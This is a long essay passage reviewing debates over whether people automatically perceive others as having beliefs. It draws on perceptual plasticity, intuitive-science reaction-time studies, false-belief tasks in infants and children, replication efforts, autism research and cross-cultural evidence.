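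Many psychologists have since come to think that beliefs and wishes alter what people see. In their 2016 review, *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 that report such effects. Researchers had reported, for instance, that a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper, that people see an object as closer when they want it, and that the world looks darker to someone who has been thinking about unethical acts. Firestone and Scholl argue that none of these studies gives compelling evidence, and that a handful of recurrent mistakes explain the results. They also set aside effects that change only what reaches the visual system and not how it is processed, as when a person shuts her eyes because she wants to see darkness.

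The review drew 34 commentaries, and *Perception, As You Make It* (Vinson, Abney and colleagues, 2017) was among the critical ones. Some commentators objected that knowledge can affect perception through attention, and others that seeing and thinking are too intertwined to separate. Fodor had admitted that attention was a "wild card". He thought that directing attention to one part of a figure is something like moving the eyes, and that people don't control how the figure then looks. That answer does not settle the objection if attention is part of how the brain builds the image.

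The reflex claim doesn't depend on who is right about hills and backpacks. Even McCauley and Henrich, who oppose Fodor, know of nobody who has shown that learning the truth about the Müller-Lyer lines makes them look equal. Some appearances persist even when people know they are false, which is enough to make the reflex claim coherent. Whether attributions of belief also persist in this way is a separate question, as is what would happen after years of practice at seeing things differently.

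### Training the eye and the ear

Churchland (1988) took up the question of practice in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, a reply to Fodor. He conceded that adopting a new belief does not change what a person sees, and asked who had ever claimed that it did. "We are all of us Copernicans, after all", he wrote, yet few people have learned to see the evening sky as a view from a turning planet. Most first-year physics students memorise Newton's laws without coming to see moving objects differently. The few who do have practised applying the laws in many situations.

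Churchland's most dramatic evidence came from people who wore lenses that turned the visual world upside down. Knowing what the lenses did didn't help them, but after about a week of moving around and handling familiar objects, the world reportedly stopped looking inverted. When they took the lenses off, they were disoriented again for a while. Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, answered that this is a special case, because bodies grow and the brain has to keep adjusting the relation between where a thing appears and where the hand must go to reach it. He pointed out that subjects adapt little when experimenters wheel them about. In Fodor's view, Churchland needed a case in which someone reshaped her perception by learning physics, and he didn't have one.

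Churchland thought music provided an example. With enough training, some people can recognise a note as middle C when they hear it, and he saw no reason why they could not learn to hear it as 262 cycles per second instead. Such a listener could work out a car's speed from its hum. If the hum is at 262 cycles per second as the car approaches and 220 as it drives away, its true pitch is about 241, and the shift of roughly 9 per cent means that the car is travelling at about 9 per cent of the speed of sound, or 65 miles per hour. The listener would also hear the low note of a flute as a frequency.

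Fodor replied that this might only be a new way of labelling the same sound. To make his case, Churchland needed to show three things, and he had shown none of them: that musical training changes what people hear as well as what they know about music, that the theory and not just hours of listening makes the difference, and that someone who studied acoustics would end up hearing differently from someone who studied harmony.

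The two men were partly arguing about different things. Churchland said that his view would survive even if training never altered a sensation, because he wanted to change the judgement a person makes on the spot. He imagined a community brought up to believe in caloric, the fluid that physicists once took heat to be. On touching a simmering kettle, its members spontaneously judge that the kettle has a high caloric pressure. Fodor thought this showed only that they would describe their experience in other words. I think Churchland has the stronger argument here, because the spontaneous judgement is what matters when someone sees that a woman thinks the shop is open. If people could learn to respond to her at once in terms of her brain states, they would have stopped seeing her as a believer, whether or not the colours and shapes they saw had changed.

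His examples have a weakness that Fodor did not press. Nearly all of them show people gaining a way of perceiving rather than losing one. A listener who learns to hear 262 cycles per second can presumably still hear middle C, and can still hear a flute. The inverting lenses come closest to a real replacement, but the old orientation was no longer useful for getting about. Explaining people by beliefs and desires, by contrast, is useful all day long, and an eliminativist in training would have to practise her new vocabulary among neighbours who kept using the old one.

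Churchland also suspected that experience produces the Müller-Lyer illusion, so different experience might remove it. The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that people who live among walls and corners learn to read the fins as the edges of rooms and buildings, and adjust the apparent length of the lines for distance. McCauley and Henrich found support for Churchland in research from the 1960s that neither he nor Fodor had discussed. Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits had arranged for people in 17 societies to compare lines of varying length, and estimated how much longer one line had to be before people judged the two to be equal. Adults in Evanston, Illinois, were strongly susceptible to the illusion, but in some societies most people were virtually immune, and the 36 San adults tested in the Kalahari hardly seemed to see it.

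Amir and Firestone argue that culture almost certainly does not produce the Müller-Lyer illusion. Other animals are subject to it, and so are people who were blind from birth and then gained their sight. It works with curves in place of straight fins, and a version of it occurs in senses other than sight. Amir and Firestone also find the historical evidence much less consistent than its reputation suggests. When W. H. R. Rivers tested several peoples in the early 1900s, he found the strongest effect among two forest peoples of southern India, stronger than among the English. Even McCauley and Henrich report that Western children are usually more susceptible than adults, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that years among carpentered corners create the illusion. Researchers working in Namibian villages have recently reported large differences between villagers and British and American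 observers in how they see other figures, so the argument about culture is not over, but the case that people learn the Müller-Lyer illusion now looks weak.

Both sides of the debate over the reflex claim distinguish what knowledge does to perception at the moment of looking from what experience does to it over weeks or years. An adult who became an eliminativist this afternoon would very probably still see people in terms of beliefs this evening, and Churchland would agree. The two sides disagree about whether she would still do so after twenty years, and whether children who grew up among people like her would.

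### Scientists in a hurry

Illusions concern how things look. Folk psychology may be more like an everyday theory that people hold before they learn the science, and several psychologists have asked what happens to such theories afterwards.

Small children like to explain nature by its purposes. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked whether physical scientists, who officially reject such explanations, would accept them when they had little time to think. Under time pressure, the scientists became more willing to accept, for example, that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion, or that the Earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light. They accepted fewer of these explanations than undergraduates did, but in a second study, according to the British Psychological Society, humanities academics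 accepted no more of them than the scientists. A long education therefore seems to restrain the habit, but an education in physics seems to restrain it no more than one in another subject.

This result may reflect hurried reading as much as a hidden belief that things have purposes. The ozone layer does protect the Earth from ultraviolet light, and someone reading fast may agree with that and miss the claim about why the layer exists.

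Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, designed a test less open to this objection. They asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 short statements from ten areas of science and mathematics as true or false, as fast as they could without losing accuracy. Common sense and science agree on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and disagree on the other half, such as "The sun revolves around the Earth" or "Air is composed of matter". The researchers built both kinds on the same patterns, kept them about equally long, and included equal numbers of true and false statements.

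Students were less accurate on the second kind in all ten areas. On matter, they got 90 per cent of the first kind right and 61 per cent of the second, and on astronomy, 83 and 66 per cent. They were also slower on the second kind, taking about 3.8 seconds on average compared with 3.3. The full 2012 study used the same number of statements with 150 students, according to Scientific American. Shtulman concluded that scientific knowledge masks people's first intuitions without replacing them, according to a summary from Occidental College, where he works.

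Some of the errors probably occurred simply because students had never learned the scientific theory, and so could not suppress an old theory in favour of it. In 2011 the students scored 47 per cent on the counterintuitive statements about evolution and 50 per cent on those about mechanics, no better than chance. The response times are better evidence, because the delay was still statistically significant in nine of the ten areas when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, from students who presumably knew the science or guessed well.

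Later studies found the same delay in other groups and other subjects. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, describe a study in which science professors were slower and less accurate on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones across ten fields, though they did better than nonscientists. Professional biologists take longer to classify plants as alive than to classify animals as alive. People with Alzheimer's disease, who have lost some of their ability to inhibit a response, may fall back on intuitive answers even with plenty of time. Shtulman and Young caution that a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may not think about whether plants are alive any more often than a nonbiologist does, so these studies don't test professionals on the facts they use every day.

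For that reason they tried to change the conflict directly. In one experiment, 100 undergraduates judged 480 statements about life and matter. Between statements, 34 saw scientific images, such as a diagram with an arrow for the force of gravity, 32 saw everyday images, such as barbells and scales, and 34 saw none. In a second experiment, 138 undergraduates did the task before and after a tutorial that explained the science and corrected common misconceptions. Both the scientific images and the tutorial made people more accurate on counterintuitive statements, but neither made them faster. If people had stopped having the wrong thought, they should have become faster. It seems more likely that they still had the wrong thought but got better at overruling it. However, a single tutorial is a very mild treatment by Churchland's standards, so it provides little evidence about what decades of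 practice could do.

If people's attributions of belief behaved like these intuitions, a trained eliminativist would still have the thought that the woman believes the shop is open, and would need a fraction of a second to set it aside. This would be weaker than the persistence of the Müller-Lyer illusion, where the lines never come to look equal, but it would still be more than a convenient habit of speech. Nobody can run the experiment, because it would need people who had mastered a successor to folk psychology, and no successor exists.

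The largest delay in the 2011 study, 0.6 seconds, was for fractions. People hesitate over whether 1/17 is greater than 1/9 because 17 is greater than 9, and they learned what those numerals mean from other people. So an intuition that people learned at school can keep interfering with better knowledge.

### Desks, books and beliefs

Noam Chomsky would say that the contest between common sense and science rests on a misunderstanding. In a 1992 essay, which a lecturer annotates passage by passage in *Chomsky 1992 (part 1)*, he argues that ordinary concepts were never meant to do the job of scientific ones. Whether something is a desk, a table or a hard bed depends on what its designer intended and how people use it. Someone can say that the book he is writing will weigh at least five pounds if anyone publishes it, using "book" for both a text that exists only in his head and a lump of paper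 that does not exist yet. London could burn down, be rebuilt further up the Thames and still be London. No scientist would want concepts like these, but no one concludes from this that books don't exist or that London is a myth.

Chomsky expects the same to hold for belief and desire. He agrees with the eliminativists that these notions will drop out of a science of the mind, but he can't see why it matters, since physicists long ago dropped the everyday notions of matter, energy and liquid too. He speculates that people have one faculty for constructing scientific theories and others that yield the concepts of common sense. The common-sense concepts "grow in the mind", much as an embryo grows into a person. If that is right, we shouldn't expect a scientific education to remove them, and people who know the science would still see the flute as a flute and the woman as having beliefs.

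The lecturer who comments on the essay finds the two faculties unnecessary. Any two theories of the same thing may divide it up differently, wherever they come from, and this is enough to explain why science has no place for desks. The objection seems right, and it removes the separate faculty, which is the only part of Chomsky's argument that bears on whether people could stop. What remains is a good reason why people need not give up the concept of belief, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to. Chomsky's support for the reflex claim is also limited because he suspects that "folk psychology", as philosophers describe it, owes something to local cultural conventions and academic habit.

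An eliminativist can also resist the comparison with desks. A physicist has no use for the concept of a desk, but she does find a solid object there with a certain mass, and she can explain why it stops a rolling ball. People likewise suppose that a belief is something that makes the woman cross the road. If neuroscientists found nothing in her that did this, calling "belief" a common-sense concept would not save the explanation. Stich showed how loosely people pick out beliefs, the same sort of looseness Chomsky finds in "book" and "London". That looseness is harmless by itself, but the eliminativist worries that there may be nothing in a person that corresponds to a belief in the way the solid object corresponds to the desk.

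### Where people differ from flutes

Anyone who knows what flutes look like can recognise one by its shape from across a room. A belief has no shape to recognise, and the woman at the shop door could make the same movements with quite different beliefs. To infer her belief from her movements, an onlooker has to consider what she wants, what she has seen and what people generally do.

This makes it hard to count attributing beliefs as perception on Fodor's own account of perception. The modules he described in 1983 have shallow outputs, such as objects that people can identify by their form, and he recognised only six kinds, one for each of the five senses and one for language. None of them identifies what other people believe. To explain attribution in the same way, psychologists would have to posit another module that takes behaviour as its input, and some have done so. People do seem to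 see directly that one thing is chasing another, even when both are only moving shapes, but that is much less than seeing what the pursuer believes. Putnam's remark that we perceive one another as believing things fits ordinary speech, but people also say they can see that a company is in trouble, so ordinary speech is weak evidence that we perceive beliefs.

The other difference is that people have to learn what a flute is. Someone from a society without flutes would see a metal tube with keys on it, and might take it for part of a machine. When Churchland cited reading as something the eyes did not evolve to do, Fodor replied that people also learn to recognise automobiles. He thought they learn to infer what a thing is from its shape and colour, and that this learning does not change the visual system. If so, an adult who recognises a car or a flute at a glance is using something she learned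 so long ago that she no longer notices using it.

Seeing a flute as a flute is a learned habit that has become effortless and hard to suppress, though people cite it to show how deep-seated the habit of seeing beliefs must be. People might learn the concept of belief in the same way, since children spend years among adults who talk constantly about what people think and want. To find out, psychologists have had to test children too young to have learned much from that talk.

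## The case for an innate theory of mind

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to another cupboard. The children had to point to where the boy would look when he came back. The correct answer was the first cupboard, since he doesn't know about the move. None of the three-year-olds got this right in both versions of the story they heard, compared with 57 per cent of the children between four and six and 86 per cent of those between six and nine.

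Psychologists call this a false-belief task, a test of whether someone expects another person to act on a mistaken belief. If the chocolate had stayed where it was, a child could have pointed to the right cupboard by thinking only about the chocolate.

In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled the results of 178 studies testing whether children understand false beliefs. Children of two and a half were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time. By about three years and eight months they were right half the time, and they kept improving. Guesses would have been right half the time, so the youngest children were not guessing. They expected people to look for an object where it really was.

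Three-year-olds make a similar mistake about themselves. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington let children open a sweet packet that turned out to contain pencils, then asked what they had thought was in it before they opened it. Many three-year-olds answered "pencils". This fits Sellars's story of Jones, in which people have to learn to report their own thoughts.

*Reading Minds versus Following Rules* (Saxe, Schulz and Jiang, 2006) describes the standard interpretation, which is that three-year-olds do not understand how the contents of a thought can differ from reality. Gopnik and Wellman think that children come to understand this when their earlier theory of the mind keeps making wrong predictions. If so, children learn the concept of belief, and the nativists are wrong.

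### Leslie's mechanism

Alan Leslie, the best-known nativist, thinks that three-year-olds already have the concept of belief and fail the test for another reason. His theory grew out of work on pretend play. When a mother talks into a banana, her eighteen-month-old child can join in without becoming confused about what bananas and telephones are. Leslie (2000) argues that the child represents the scene in four parts: an agent (the mother), an attitude (pretending), an anchor (the banana, the real object the attitude concerns), and a content ("it is a telephone"). If the attitude is believing instead of pretending, the same four parts describe a mother who has mistaken a banana for a telephone.

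Leslie, Friedman and German (2004), in *Core mechanisms in 'theory of mind'*, explain how a child would use such representations in a story where Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out:

1. The child takes in what Sally does and what she has been in a position to see.
2. A specialised "theory of mind mechanism" produces candidates for what Sally believes, such as that the marble is in the basket or that it is in the box.
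3. Each candidate starts with some pull on the child's attention. The one that the child herself takes to be true has the strongest pull, since people's everyday beliefs are usually true.
4. A separate selection process reviews the candidates. Because Sally did not see the move, it weakens the pull of the true one.
5. The child attributes the candidate that now has the strongest pull, and combines it with Sally's desire for the marble to predict where she will look.

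Three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks because they cannot yet hold back the true candidate at step 4. This kind of self-control develops slowly during the preschool years, and children who do well on other tests of it also tend to do well on false-belief tasks.

Leslie and his colleagues tested the account with a harder story. Sally wants to put a piece of fish in one of two boxes, but not the one with a sick kitten in it. While she is away, the kitten moves to the other box. Sally will avoid the box where she thinks the kitten is, so she will go to the one where it really is. The child has to hold back two responses, one because Sally's belief is false and one because she wants to avoid something. Only about 35 per cent of the four- and five-year-olds who passed the ordinary task predicted her action correctly. In one experiment, 25 per cent passed with the usual question, but 71 per cent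 did when the experimenter asked where Sally would try first, a wording meant to draw attention to her belief.

In a version with three boxes, the box that now holds the kitten and the box that never held it are both correct answers. Leslie's group reasoned that if a child applies the two inhibitions at the same moment, they cancel out and her attention stays on the kitten's real location. If she applies them in turn, her attention ends up on the box that never held the kitten. Of the six-year-olds, 93 per cent chose the box with the kitten in it, whereas adults tend to choose the one that never held it.

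Gopnik and Wellman's theory gives no reason to expect this preference, so the preference is good evidence for a selection process. But it is not evidence that the concept of belief is innate, because a child who had learned the concept at three would still have to choose among the things Sally might believe, and could be just as bad at choosing.

### What Leslie takes to be innate

Leslie compares the theory of mind mechanism to colour vision. The visual system supplies representations of red and green and ties them to things in the world, so children do not have to work out that colours exist. In the same way, he thinks, the mechanism supplies the concepts of believing, desiring and pretending and directs the child's attention to these states so that she can learn about them. He does not claim that babies know facts about the mind or have a theory of it. The mechanism matures in the second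 year of life, so "innate" here means unlearned, not present at birth.

His main argument is that nobody can learn about a thing without noticing it, and beliefs are invisible. Children see the effects of electrons and Newton's laws all day, yet no preschooler discovers either. Gopnik could reply that this comparison ignores the help children get. Parents constantly say things like "Daddy thinks you're asleep" to toddlers, but they don't talk to them about electrons.

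Even on Leslie's account, much of the skill is learned. Children have to find out when people are likely to be wrong, and the selection process responds to knowledge and instruction. Leslie and his colleagues even consider that children may learn, some time between 15 and 30 months, to assume that others' beliefs are true. But the theory of mind mechanism itself may be a module, which would make its output hard to prevent. If Leslie and his colleagues are right, adults' knowledge affects which belief they attribute to the woman at the shop door, but candidate beliefs come to mind whether or not they think beliefs exist, which is close to the reflex claim.

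### Infants who seem to expect mistakes

If the concept matures in the second year, a test without questions might reveal it long before the age of four. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, tried this with 56 infants of fifteen months, relying on the tendency of infants to look longer at events they do not expect. An actor put a toy in a green box and then reached in for it twice. What happened next depended on the group:

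- The actor watched the yellow box move while the toy stayed in the green one.
- She watched the toy move from the green box to the yellow one.
- The toy moved to the yellow box while she was out of sight.
- She watched the toy move to the yellow box, but it moved back while she was out of sight.

She then reached into one of the boxes. In all four groups, infants looked longer if she reached into the box she should have thought was empty. The last group's result is the most informative, because the toy was back where it started and the infants still seemed to expect her to search the yellow box. Leslie (2005) called the findings a landmark and lowered his estimate of when the concept of belief matures from the third year of life to the second.

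Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that two-year-olds look ahead to where a mistaken person will reach. An actor sat behind a panel with two windows, each above a box, and watched a puppet hide a ball in one of the boxes. Whenever the windows lit up and a chime sounded, she reached through the window above the ball. In the test, the puppet took the ball away while her back was turned, so that the ball could not attract the child's eyes. The researchers tested 36 children and analysed 20, ten in each of two versions of the story. Most looked first at the window above the box where the actor should have expected the ball.

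In other experiments, infants had to do something. Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) found that eighteen-month-olds took account of an adult's false belief when they helped him get a toy. In Woo (2022), *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, two characters each opened a box for a third who wanted a particular toy. When the two characters had not seen someone switch the toys beforehand, toddlers preferred the one who mistakenly opened the toy's old box, meaning to help, to the one who happened to open the right box. When the two characters had seen the switch, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the toy in it.

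Nativists then had to explain why a child who understands false belief at fifteen months fails a simple question about it at three. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) mention the possibility that answering a question about the future leaves a toddler with too few mental resources to think about beliefs. Leslie pointed to a similar gap in what children know about objects. Young infants look longer when one solid thing seems to pass through another, yet toddlers search for hidden things as if that could happen. Failing a question is therefore weak evidence that a child lacks a concept.

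But the selection process may operate even when nobody asks a question. Wang and Leslie, in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, tracked eye movements in non-verbal tasks and found that both preschoolers and adults were biased towards attributing true beliefs. They take this bias to be part of mature mindreading, a sensible first guess that others share one's own beliefs. The fifteen-month-olds are then puzzling, because they seem to lack a bias that adults still have.

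### When other laboratories tried

Southgate and Csibra helped to repeat their 2007 study in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021). The team showed the original films to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, and excluded 70 for inattention or other reasons. Of the other 90, only 49 looked to the correct window in the last practice film, where the actor had no false belief and the children needed only to follow what she wanted. Of those 49, 22 looked to the correct side in the test, no better than chance. The team concluded that the films do not reliably get two-year-olds to predict anything. The result removes one of the main reasons for thinking that two-year-olds have a theory of mind, though it does not show that they lack one.

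Other researchers also had trouble repeating such findings. Kulke and Rakoczy counted 65 published and unpublished attempts with children and adults, of which fewer than half fully succeeded. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds tasks with four different measures, and could not reproduce the original results for anticipatory looking or for interacting with an adult. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, had more success with two helping tasks, but found no sign in looking times that infants use other people's false beliefs to predict behaviour. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018), in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, called the question open and asked for a large joint study.

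That study became ManyBabies 2, in which believers and sceptics designed the experiment together. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results, from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The researchers started with the difference between knowing and not knowing, which is simpler than false belief. If their films could not pick up that difference, using them to test for anything harder would be pointless.

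In the films, a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hides in a box at one of the tunnel's two exits. The bear goes in after it. For four seconds while the bear is out of sight, an eye-tracker or webcam records which exit the viewer is watching. In four practice films, the bear sees where the mouse goes and follows. In the test films, the mouse hides in one box, then switches to the other, and the bear either sees the switch or has its back turned the whole time.

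Adults behaved as predicted. Of the time they spent looking at either exit, about 58 per cent was on the mouse's side when the bear knew where the mouse was, and 38 per cent when it did not. They seem to have expected an ignorant bear to go to the wrong box. For toddlers the figures were about 56 and 66 per cent, so they looked at the mouse's exit more when the bear did not know. Neither the toddlers' age nor how well they had anticipated the bear in the practice films made a clear difference.

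The researchers came up with several explanations after seeing the results. Adults glanced back and forth between the mouse and the bear as the mouse changed boxes, while toddlers mostly watched the mouse and may have lost track of what the bear could see. The toddlers may also have been thinking harder than the adults, expecting the mouse to give itself away so that the game could go on. Zimmer (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* includes the study, calls for more research.

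Toddlers have distinguished knowledge from ignorance in many simpler experiments, so this result does not prove that they are unaware of what others know. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (June 2026) listed the study among several large ones whose results were null or the opposite of what researchers had expected, and warned that larger samples do not fix a poor measure. An infant who looks longer at something may be surprised, interested or confused. Still, the case for a concept of belief in infancy relied heavily on how closely the results of many small experiments agreed, and they no longer do.

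### What else infants might be doing

Even if Onishi and Baillargeon's result is sound, infants might produce it without the concept of belief. Ted Ruffman and Josef Perner, replying to Leslie in 2005, suggested that the infant's brain simply registers combinations of a person, an object and a place, and that infants look longer at a new combination. They also suggested that infants might follow a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them", which would lead them to expect what the infants in the study seemed to expect. Leslie objected that three-year-olds show no sign of the rule when an experimenter asks them where Sally will look. Ruffman and Perner answered that three-year-olds often look at the empty location, as they would if they followed the rule, even while they give the wrong answer aloud.

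Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly turned this kind of suggestion into a theory with two systems. The early one is fast and tracks what they call registrations. A person registers an object at a place if she has come across it there, and she will then act as if it is still there. Tracking registrations is enough to predict where someone will search for a toy that has moved, but not to represent how someone thinks of an object. For example, a man may hide from his boss but chat happily to a masked stranger, not realizing that the stranger is his boss. A list of who has met whom, and where, will not explain why. To explain his behavior, people need the later system, which is slower, more flexible and able to handle beliefs proper.

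The two-systems account therefore predicts that infants will succeed when a person is wrong about where something is and fail when she is wrong about what it is. Jason Low and Joseph Watts found this pattern in the eye movements of children and adults in 2013. But in 2015 Frances Buttelmann and colleagues reported that eighteen-month-olds took account of an adult's mistake about an object's identity. The evidence on both sides comes from methods whose results have been hard to replicate. If Butterfill and Apperly are right, the early system does not attribute beliefs, so the reflex claim has a problem however automatic that system is.

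György Gergely and Gergely Csibra credit infants with even less. In their best-known experiment, published in 1995, twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. When the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the small circle made the same jump than if it went straight across. They apparently expected it to take the most efficient route to its goal. To form this expectation, an infant needs to represent a goal, an action and the layout of the scene, but not anyone's mental states. She bases the expectation on the scene as she herself sees it.

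An infant who understood actions only in terms of goals would expect Onishi and Baillargeon's actor to reach for the toy where it really was, whether or not the actor had seen it move. The 2005 results contradict that prediction. The ManyBabies 2 results fit it better, since the toddlers looked towards the mouse's real position in both test films. An understanding of goals alone doesn't explain why they did so more when the bear didn't know where the mouse was, but neither does any other proposed account.

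If children really do understand false beliefs at fifteen months, that would be awkward for Gopnik and Wellman, though not fatal, because it would leave children barely a year to gather evidence for a theory. The order in which children learn about minds fits Gopnik and Wellman's account better. Wellman and David Liu found that children first understand that people can want different things, then that people can have different beliefs, then that someone who has not looked in a box does not know what is in it, and finally that someone can believe what is false. A theory that children build up piece by piece should develop in an order like this, but so might a mechanism that matures in stages.

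Daniel Hutto denies that infants have a theory or a module for belief. He thinks they respond directly to other people's attitudes, without attributing any content to those attitudes. Children later learn to explain actions by beliefs and desires, in his view, from the stories adults tell them about people who act for reasons. He predicts no particular pattern of looking in infancy, so the infant experiments provide little evidence for or against his view. He does predict that people who grow up without such stories will be slow to understand false beliefs, and two kinds of evidence bear on this prediction.

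### Deaf signers in Nicaragua

Until the late 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and no common language. When new schools brought deaf children together, the children began to create one. The first pupils' signing was fairly rudimentary, and younger children who arrived in the 1980s made it much richer. In a study published in 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared the two groups using a false-belief task that needed hardly any language, in which people chose the picture that completed a story.

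The older signers were adults with decades of social experience, but most of them failed the false-belief task, and they rarely used signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. The younger signers did much better on the task and used these signs much more often. Two years later, some of the older signers had learned more mental-state signs, and they also did better on the task.

This is hard for Leslie to explain. He can attribute a three-year-old's failure to weak self-control, but there is no reason to think these healthy adults had less self-control than a five-year-old. He could say that the signers had the concept all along and that language taught them when to apply it, or how to handle that kind of test. The study was also small, with fewer than twenty people. Even so, it suggests that a person can spend years in family life and work without being able to use the concept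 of belief as well as most five-year-olds.

Hearing children are also exposed to talk about minds long before they can pass the test. Zimmer's thesis includes a study of 199 toddlers aged 27 months who heard one speaker say that she knew where something was and another say that she thought she knew. They looked more towards the place named by the speaker who said she knew. This result doesn't show whether they had already learned something about knowing from the way adults use the word, or had the concept first and attached the word to it.

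### Autism

Leslie's other main evidence comes from autism. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally and Anne story to 20 autistic children with an average age of nearly twelve, and 16 failed. Twelve of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, although their language was on average less developed than the autistic children's. So did 23 of 27 preschoolers without a diagnosis. The researchers argued that if autistic children could fail this test while doing well on others, theory of mind must depend on a mechanism of its own, which autism impairs.

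The claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind spread widely, but it was too strong from the start, since four of the 20 autistic children in the original study passed the false-belief task. Later studies found that autistic people with good language skills often pass. Francesca Happé estimated that an autistic child needs the vocabulary of a typical nine-year-old to have an even chance of passing. Children who aren't autistic can also fail. In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal found that most of the deaf children they tested, who came from hearing families and had learned to sign late, failed. Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, notes that the task also requires general abilities, such as following the language of the story and remembering its details. A child might fail for lack of any of these abilities.

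When autistic adults passed the spoken tests, researchers looked for a subtler difference. Atsushi Senju and colleagues reported in 2009 that autistic adults who could answer the questions did not spontaneously look to where a mistaken person would search. But they used a version of the films that Kampis and colleagues later found unreliable. Zimmer and colleagues compared brain scans of 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults who watched the same film twice. They expected the regions linked with theory of mind to respond earlier the second time, at least in the non-autistic group, but found this in neither group. They did find a difference between the groups in one complex scene. In a 2019 review of the field, Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau found that several classic results had failed to replicate and that scores on different theory of mind tests often did not correlate.

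Some autistic people find it hard to follow what others think, just as non-autistic people often struggle to understand them. This difficulty need not come from a damaged concept of belief. An infant who pays less attention to faces and voices will have fewer chances to learn about minds, so she would also pass the test late if everyone had to learn the concept. Brain specialisation is equally ambiguous, because a region can respond to things whose concept is learned. Ruffman and Perner pointed out that a region once thought to be dedicated to faces also responds to cars in car enthusiasts.

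### Children in other countries

Nearly all children eventually pass false-belief tasks, but at different ages. In the 2001 analysis, at the age when half of American children answered correctly, about 69 per cent of Australian children and about 40 per cent of Japanese children did. Liu, Wellman and colleagues later compared children in mainland China, Hong Kong and North America, and found that they followed similar paths but some communities were two or more years behind others. That gap is large for an ability that matures by itself, but it is less of a problem for Leslie, who would attribute it to the selection process.

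The order of the steps also varies a little. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025), Chinese children may grasp that seeing leads to knowing before they grasp that people can have different beliefs, whereas in Western samples the order is reversed. Wellman has linked the difference to Chinese parents' emphasis on knowledge when talking to their children. If children build their theory of mind from evidence, the order should vary with the evidence they get. But the two steps are close together, and children in both groups understand false belief only after both.

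The most interesting exceptions come from the Pacific, where anthropologists have described societies whose members say nobody can know what is in another person's mind. Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey, who brought much of this work together in 2008, call this claim the doctrine of the opacity of other minds. Bambi Schieffelin found that the Bosavi people of Papua New Guinea avoid guessing aloud at what others think or intend. In Samoa, Elinor Ochs observed that adults who could not understand a child tended to ask her to repeat herself rather than guess what she meant.

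Most of the evidence suggests that the doctrine governs what these people may say, rather than whether they attribute beliefs. If they really attributed none, the reflex claim would be false of whole societies. But the same anthropologists describe lying, secrets, suspicion and worry about other people's intentions, and deceiving a neighbour seems to require some idea of what the neighbour will then think. Webb Keane suggests that the doctrine is partly about who may put someone's thoughts into words. Similarly, a British guest who would never mention her host's salary has usually still formed an opinion of it.

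A norm about speech could nonetheless affect how children develop. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble found that most of the Samoan children they tested did not pass a false-belief task until about the age of eight, and that some failed even in their early teens. Hutto could say that these children had heard too little talk about thoughts. But the test requires a child to tell a stranger what someone will do because of what he thinks, which is what the norm discourages. Clark Barrett and colleagues avoided this problem in 2013 by testing young children's spontaneous responses in Fiji, Ecuador and China. In all three places the children responded much as Western children had. This supports the idea of an early ability that does not depend on local customs, though the study used the same family of methods whose results later proved hard to replicate.

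The Pacific cases therefore show that a society can manage even if its members very rarely talk about beliefs to explain what people do. This is part of what Churchland thought possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has stopped seeing others as having beliefs.

### Agents and goals before beliefs

Nativists have a stronger case for the social tendencies that come before an understanding of belief. Schuwerk and Rakoczy (2021) review evidence that infants turn towards other people from birth, and that even newborns prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies. The first ManyBabies project confirmed that preference in infants across 67 laboratories. The preference was stronger in infants growing up with North American English, the language of the recordings, so experience matters too. But newborns have had almost no time to learn that people are worth attending to, so some of this attention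 is very probably innate.

Infants recognize other people's goals within the first year. Amanda Woodward showed in 1998 that infants who have watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys look longer when it reaches for the other toy than when it reaches for the same toy in a new place. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026) presents evidence that infants also expect a single agent to act coherently. Infants who saw contrary goals pursued seemed readier to accept that two people were involved, though the effect was modest and the experiment small. In the pilot studies for ManyBabies 2, when toddlers only had to work out where a bear wanted to go, they looked first at the correct exit more than two-thirds of the time.

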